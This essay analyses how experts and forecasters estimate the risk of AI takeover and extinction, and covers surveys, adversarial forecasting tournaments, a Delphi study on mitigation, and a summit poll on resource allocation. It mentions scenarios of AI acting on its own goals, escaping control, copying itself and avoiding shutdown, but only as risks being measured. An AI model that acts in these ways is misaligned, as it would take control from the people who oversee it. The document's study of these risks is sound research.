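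In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reported the warning in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover: AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano called this a terrible situation and said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition. The high risk was therefore of losing control, and the deaths were a further possibility. Wells's subheading is "AI will probably kill most of us", a remark the piece dates to the following night. It is unclear from that line alone whether "probably" assumes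 that a takeover has happened.

Christiano's other estimates that month also cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). For the next three years, he put it at about 50% if AI companies took no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This last estimate is about what AI could do, so it can be much higher than the 10% for a takeover without contradicting it. Christiano may well be more worried than he was in 2023, but the 50% doesn't show that his estimate has more than doubled from the 22% he gave then,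 because the 22% allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover and had no calendar date.

The estimates of other researchers in 2026 are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date.
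- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Hubinger and Williams might disagree enormously about AI, or Williams might expect regulation to work. Their numbers are compatible with either.

### Does asking about extinction inflate the answer?

Some AI researchers object that asking about extinction makes people take it too seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines could outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because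 the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

These complaints don't fit the results very well. The assumption about machines was part of the "extremely bad" question, which had the lowest mean of the four. The version of the extinction question that did specify a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest mean. But critics can also use this second result, because if naming a cause is enough to double the median, respondents can't have had very firm probabilities.

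Other answers in the survey also seemed to depend on how the question was worded. The forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, though the two events sound almost identical. In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates in that study gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

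Grace doubts that this happened to the AI researchers. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to answer 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who hadn't. The rounding argument assumes that respondents had a number in mind. A respondent who didn't, and who wanted to say "unlikely but not crazy", might easily write 5%.

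Grace has a better answer to the charge that the sample was full of worried people. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. When Grace looked only at people who had given the social effects of such AI little or no thought, the median was still 5%, so activists can't have produced the headline number. But because many respondents had hardly considered the subject, the survey is rather poor evidence about the future, even though it is good evidence that concern extends beyond a small group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, suggests that such surveys may instead include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

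In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks" and criticised the earlier survey for a framing that left no room for other concerns.

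The 3% is somewhat too low for comparison with the 2023 question, because the team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because it leaves out worries about alignment and control. An answer could count in more than one category, so the three together come to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority. The sample is also less complete than Grace's, since about 7.6% of the people invited started the London survey, while 15% answered in 2023.

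The 3% figure is still compatible with a 5% median. A researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and yet name misinformation as their main worry, because they already see it every day. A person's top worry, like the concern that pollsters measure, depends on how likely and how bad an outcome is, and perhaps on how soon it could happen. The 2023 respondents would probably have given the London team similar answers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem.

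Unprompted answers better indicate what researchers think about at work, while prompted answers better indicate what they will accept as possible when someone raises it. For deciding how much to spend on prevention, the prompted probability is closer to the probability used in the formula, but it still doesn't refer to a clearly defined outcome. Neither survey shows what share of the risk extra effort would remove.

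The 2023 survey came closest to that with some questions about alignment. Respondents read a short argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Those who saw the problem as important but hard may have expected a low *f* or thought the work could wait until AI was more advanced. In a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, but that research covered much more than extinction.

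## Sceptical and concerned forecasters: a gap that shrinks over a longer horizon

Many of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey had given the risk little thought. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has paid smaller groups to think about it for weeks and debate it with one another.

The institute began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years). The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Neither group changed the other's views much, although the organisers rewarded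 persuasive arguments.

Some readers blamed the participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a second project, an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

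### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder (now called Coefficient Giving), had recommended some of them. Because the organisers chose participants for their opposing views, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

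The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy about a hundredth of today's size. A takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable would not count, however little power they had.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

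| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explains little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the one-sentence statement that AI researchers and executives signed that May. That participant must have thought that more caution could remove much of the risk. This is a belief about tractability, but it appears in the results only as a lower probability.

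Another participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while. Someone who thinks permanent loss of control is nearly as bad as extinction should be almost as worried as before.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well either. Each group could list the other's main arguments. The sceptics said that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, that killing every last person is hard, and that theories about AI deserve little weight until somebody sees the danger in practice. The concerned participants turned the first argument around and said that a long chain of things would have to go right for people to survive. (One reader of the institute's summary noticed that this point, which came first on the concerned group's list, was missing when the sceptics listed that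 group's arguments.)

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to claim that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will continue to live safely alongside something smarter than they are.

### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction caused by AI, whether people used AI to cause it, AI intended it or it was an accident. They also included AI reducing the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and AI or its misuse lowering wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The wellbeing score was people's average rating of their own lives in the median country, then Bolivia at about 5.7.

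| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summed this up by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is true, but the sceptics' figure rose from 0.12% to 30% when the question covered both a longer period and more outcomes.

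The second row of the table lets us separate the effects of these changes, but only partly, because nobody asked about extinction alone over a thousand years. The concerned group's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 is nearly 170 times the sceptics'. Adding the other outcomes, with the same deadline, reduces the ratio to less than five, and extending the deadline reduces it to four-thirds. The wider set of outcomes therefore accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. In percentage points, however, the wider set increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period brought it down to 10. The ratio matters more for working out how many times more one group should pay to remove a given fraction of the risk, while the gap in percentage points matters more for the absolute difference in expected harm.

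At least up to 2100, the sceptics also mostly feared very low wellbeing, while the concerned group mostly feared extinction. The sceptics' medians were 4% for very low wellbeing because people misuse AI and 2.5% for very low wellbeing without such intent, while their medians for the three kinds of extinction totalled less than 0.1%. The concerned group gave 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction, and only 3% in total to the two kinds of low wellbeing.

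These losses are far from equally bad on most moral views. A fall in wellbeing to 3.9 need not kill anyone, and the survey set no minimum duration, so one terrible decade would count. For a total utilitarian, that decade would be a tiny loss compared with extinction, and so would losing half the population if humanity recovered. The sceptics' 30% might therefore represent a much smaller expected loss than the concerned group's 40%. But much of the 30% might instead be the risk of extinction after 2200, and the organisers didn't ask for a breakdown that far ahead.

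The 30% is also imprecise. It comes from the sceptics' median forecast of a 70% chance that none of the bad outcomes would happen, but their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, the same as the concerned group's. Medians don't have to add up, and one or two people in a group of 11 can shift them a good deal.

### Why the date matters

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The groups differed much more on when AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

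The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between these two events. Some important tasks might still need people long after AI could do most of them, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might also need much better bodies before they could control physical resources. And people might decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

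Suppose two people both see a 35% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thousand years, but one expects it around 2045 and the other around 2450. If they care only about people now alive, the second has almost no reason to work on it, since those people will be dead by then. If they are total utilitarians, the date hardly changes *L*, because four centuries are a small part of a future that could last a million years. But the date could change *f* a great deal. People in 2400 will know far more about the AI they are dealing with and can do most of the work themselves, so money spent now may remove very little of the risk. The exception is anything that has to be done early, such as preventing a decision that later generations couldn't reverse.

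The two groups can nearly agree about the risk over the next thousand years and still disagree about what to do this year. If we add up the medians for the three periods, about nine-tenths of the risk the concerned group forecasts falls before 2100, compared with about a fifth for the sceptics.

The concerned group's forecasts also fit an extreme version of what Thorstad calls the time of perils, with 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. Presumably the group thinks that by 2100 humanity will either have lost control or have learned to keep it. For the sceptics, the most dangerous century is the next one, and some danger remains long afterwards. A total utilitarian who shares the sceptics' forecasts therefore has a lower *p* for this century and a somewhat lower *L*, since more danger remains after surviving until 2100.

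A sceptic can still think that AI risk deserves priority now. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". This is a reasonable position, since with eight billion people alive, the 1% chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths. It is less convincing when a policy requires serious sacrifices, because a sacrifice worth making to avoid 1.2 billion expected deaths may not be worth making to avoid 48 million.

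The organisers never asked how bad each outcome would be, or how much of the risk extra effort would remove. Answers to some of their questions could supply the second figure, but only if read as cause and effect. The median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 9% if a six-month pause happened by 2030, and their answers implied about 22% if it didn't. On a causal reading, the pause would remove more than half the risk.

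Rosenberg and colleagues warn against that reading. They think most participants treated each event as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030, and a world that had agreed on a pause would probably be careful in other ways too. The same problem can make a good policy look bad. New regulation might reduce the risk, but if governments pass it only after AI has done something frightening, a forecaster who hears about it could reasonably become more worried.

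### The search for a deciding question

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Most would have answers by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four others. The best one for closing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

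The pair whose disagreement this question would reduce by the median amount is a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael. Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If the testers found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap in percentage points. If the testers hadn't found them by the deadline, Blake would hardly move and Yael would drop to 19.4%. When the two cases are weighted by how likely the pair thought they were, the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. Most of that reduction comes from Yael's lower forecast if the abilities aren't found.

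The low figure is partly arithmetic, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any news that would raise their estimate to 1%. The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group would be much less worried if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all. Many sceptics would be swayed if superforecasters became more worried.

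The forecasters also disagreed about what some events would mean. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, and eight said it would make them less worried. Some of the ten saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and some of the eight saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Agreement about growth would therefore not resolve the disagreement about risk.

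*Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The project is good evidence that a few more weeks of discussion would not have brought the participants to agreement. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers had chosen them for their opposing views.

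### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Counting only advances that occurred favours anyone who expects a lot of progress, so these averages exaggerate how much better the experts did.

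These errors weaken some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. If AI advances faster than superforecasters expect, "2100 is too soon" becomes a weaker reason for giving a low probability. The argument that killing everybody is difficult depends less on the date.

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 its superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than its experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work). Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median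 superforecaster forecast was 2047.

Even these forecasters may be too cautious. They predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

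| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 happen to be close to those from 2022, when superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe and AI experts gave 12%. So different expectations about how fast AI will progress could be enough to produce a gap of that size. They probably weren't the whole explanation in 2022, because the two groups often agreed about AI's near future and still disagreed about extinction.

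The speed of progress also affects how AI compares with other dangers. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Someone choosing between work on AI and pandemics might therefore change their mind because of a forecast of how fast technology will progress, without changing their moral views.

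AI progress could be slow because the technology turns out to be harder than people thought, which is different from a government holding back technology that works. The drop from 10% to 2% is therefore not a measure of tractability, meaning that slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily remove four-fifths of the risk. An estimate of *f* would need to be based on a specific government action and its chance of success.

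We can't average the two rows either, because that requires a probability for each scenario. When the panel first considered the rapid scenario, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that it was the best match for reality. This is a forecast of the panel's vote, which can differ from the probability of the scenario itself. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

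The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit the launch of a new AI system for safety reasons by 2030. The experts' median forecast was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as limiting a launch, because Anthropic had already released both models.

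Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so they were already assuming that governments would act when they gave their low probabilities. The panel didn't ask for separate forecasts with and without a restriction, so its figures for catastrophe don't show how much difference the panellists thought a restriction would make.

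## Surveys that ask about severity, mitigation and resources separately

In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts for forecasts with and without extra effort to reduce the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and scams to weapons and AI systems with goals of their own. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

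The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". MIT FutureTech gives the whole scale, which covers ten types of harm. Here are three of them:

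| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
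| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

This survey comes closer to separating probability from badness than the earlier ones, because each expert gave a probability for every level of harm. But the levels are very wide. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a crash that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts the same as a plague that kills ten million people, and the same as extinction. For a total utilitarian, nearly all the differences in *L* that matter fall within the top level.

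The scale also implies inconsistent dollar values for lives. The top of the "substantial" level pairs 99 casualties with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The bottom of the "catastrophic" level pairs a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

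The researchers ranked the risks by average severity. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, they numbered the severity levels from 1 to 5, multiplied each number by its probability and added up the results. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm therefore scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or causing a catastrophe. Most people would not consider the certain loss of a few dozen lives as bad as a 50% chance of losing a million.

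The top five risks on this measure were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing at the expense of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their scores ran only from 3.44 to 3.49, although the chance of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The separate probabilities are more useful than the ranking for choosing between these risks.

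Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. It would be a mistake to add these figures up, because an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them into one figure. They also look far higher than the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, but those forecasts were for events that kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some had volunteered and all rated risks in their own fields.

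It is also unclear what the experts were comparing the harm with. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes one expert who objected that job losses already cause substantial harm, even if AI is good on balance. If 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lose a year's work, they lose $10 million in pay, however much everyone else gains. Slattery, one of the researchers, wrote a summary called *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). In a reply to it, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they barely changed, the experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. Adding up all the harm that involves AI could therefore greatly overstate *L*.

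### What the mitigations would achieve

Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk. The table gives their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 for seven of the risks. The last column shows the reduction divided by the original probability, and is approximate because most of the figures are rounded. The figures for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from PPC Land.

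| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

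Of these seven, mitigation would help most with competitive dynamics and least with environmental harm. (Only 34 of the experts claimed to know about environmental harm, so its figures are among the shakiest.)

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, so reasonable effort can't fully fix any of them, not only the five that PPC Land describes that way. The experts expected mitigation to remove about the same share of the risk from dangerous capabilities as from false information. Dangerous capabilities stayed above 10% because that risk started much higher, so staying above 10% doesn't mean that a risk is hard to reduce.

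The last column is the nearest thing to *f* in any of the surveys so far. The experts considered the same risk twice, with only the level of effort changed, so their answers are easier to read as cause and effect than forecasts that depend on whether a pause happens. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the biggest percentage-point reductions might show which risks experts think are easiest to reduce, or might occur where measures are already under way or where there was more risk to remove. Dividing by the original probability partly corrects for differences in the original risk, but doesn't address the other possibilities.

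A bigger difficulty is that Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the effort. They kept the description short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would sway the answers without meaning much to the experts. One expert might have imagined better content filters and another an international treaty, so the 44% for dangerous capabilities is an average of answers that may assume different efforts.

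The description also leaves out the cost. If removing 44% of a risk costs $1 billion, each dollar does a thousand times as much good as it would if the same reduction cost $1 trillion. Calling the efforts "cost-effective" doesn't help, because a reader might want to find out whether any effort against the risk is worth its cost.

The project's own summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, introduces several experts' comments as views on "tractability". The initiative's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* joins the two scenarios with lines and says they illustrate "how interventions could shift risk levels". In the paper, Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk is. The paper's wording is safer but perhaps too modest, because the answers do show that experts believe realistic efforts could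 remove a good part of the danger, though not which efforts.

### Who would have to act

The mitigation scenario assumes that organisations and governments act. A charity or a single government can't bring that about alone, so its impact depends on how much it can change the chance that they do. Suppose a campaign makes the whole package five percentage points more likely. The package would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 points, so the campaign reduces it by about half a point. This makes *f* a little over 2% for the campaign, compared with 44% for the whole package.

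Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for addressing each risk. The experts gave their highest ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. The question combined an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating doesn't show that the actor can or will reduce the risk.

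A follow-up, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the second doubt is serious. It examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Companies whose role made them most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% the risk that AI might act against human goals. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics, the risk that mitigation would reduce most according to the table above. However, a company can work on a risk without mentioning it, and the sample excluded several leading developers because they were not publicly listed.

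The risk from competitive dynamics may matter even more than its own figures suggest. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Slowing a race could also reduce the threat from weapons and dangerous capabilities, but a survey that treats the 24 risks separately can't measure that benefit.

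Another way to turn a probability into a decision is to set a limit on acceptable risk. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, let people in national security set their own limits. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached the highest level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the team says that over half put the risk of losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable.

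These answers are more useful for making a decision than a probability alone, but they don't reveal the probability. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept only 1% thinks the risk is too high, while someone who puts it at 20% and would accept 30% does not.

### High risk, but no more resources

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, in February, its organisers asked attendees how large the risk was and where more resources should go. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, although most people were clearly thinking about AI.

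Like the question that Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers, this one combined extinction and disempowerment, and the respondents' comments show that they understood disempowerment differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed. A third would have excluded a deliberate handover to successors who kept many of our values.

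The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin". Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Work on improving the future beyond mere survival averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) averaged −0.14.

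That looks odd from a group so worried about the future. But a problem can deserve a large share of all resources, which is its total priority, without deserving the next dollar, which is its marginal priority. Suppose a misaligned takeover has a 20% chance and people already spend $200 million a year on preventing it. Human takeover has a 5% chance and gets $10 million. The two would be equally bad, and doubling the spending on either would remove 2% of its risk. (All these numbers are invented.)

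| | Misaligned AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 5% |
| Current spending | $200 million | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| Risk removed by that $1 million, in percentage points | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Best division of the same $210 million | $168 million | $42 million |

The extra million does five times as much good against human takeover as against misaligned AI, although human takeover is only a quarter as likely. If every further doubling of spending also removes 2% of the original risk, the best split is proportional to probability, so four-fifths of the money should still go to misaligned AI. Someone who accepted these numbers would answer "less" even though they thought misaligned AI deserved most of the budget.

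Some respondents reasoned in roughly this way. One thought all the problems deserved much more support, so they answered mainly by how neglected each one was. Another wanted less spending on stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, because they thought national security agencies were likely to deal with that threat anyway. Others may have had different reasons, such as assigning a low *f* to further work on misaligned AI or believing that a human dictator could be worse than AI rule.

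The answers behind the average of −0.14 also varied with when people expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The first group also tended to give slightly higher probabilities of disaster, but the link was weak, so they may have favoured more resources simply because they thought there was less time to do the work.

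In a separate question, 58 respondents chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%. The other 85% may still have thought it useful and not wanted it to shrink, since they could choose only three kinds of work. If everyone had ranked it fourth, nobody would have chosen it.

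People who doubt that existential risk is serious rarely attend a summit about it, so the 25% is weak evidence about the views of experts in general. One critic complained that even among people who do worry, the guest list favoured one circle, and guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another thought the attendees varied too much in seniority for their average to be called the view of the field's leaders.

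The first critic also pointed out that the organisers had put several memos by prominent people on the reading list that argued for giving human takeover more priority. One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' own choice of memos, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. It is hard to say how much the memos contributed to the +0.78 without a record of who read what. The preference is strong enough that it would probably have appeared without them, but it is weaker evidence than if 43 people had reached the same view independently.

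The wording of the resources question is a more serious problem for interpreting the −0.14 average. Some respondents may have assumed that the total budget could grow and asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that if they wanted more for human takeover, they had to take it from something else, and misaligned AI was an obvious choice. If someone in the second group answered "less", that doesn't mean that the work is going badly or that they would cut it if new money arrived. The average would also have been above zero if nine of the 59 respondents had answered one step higher.

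## The dispute over the value of a future run by AI

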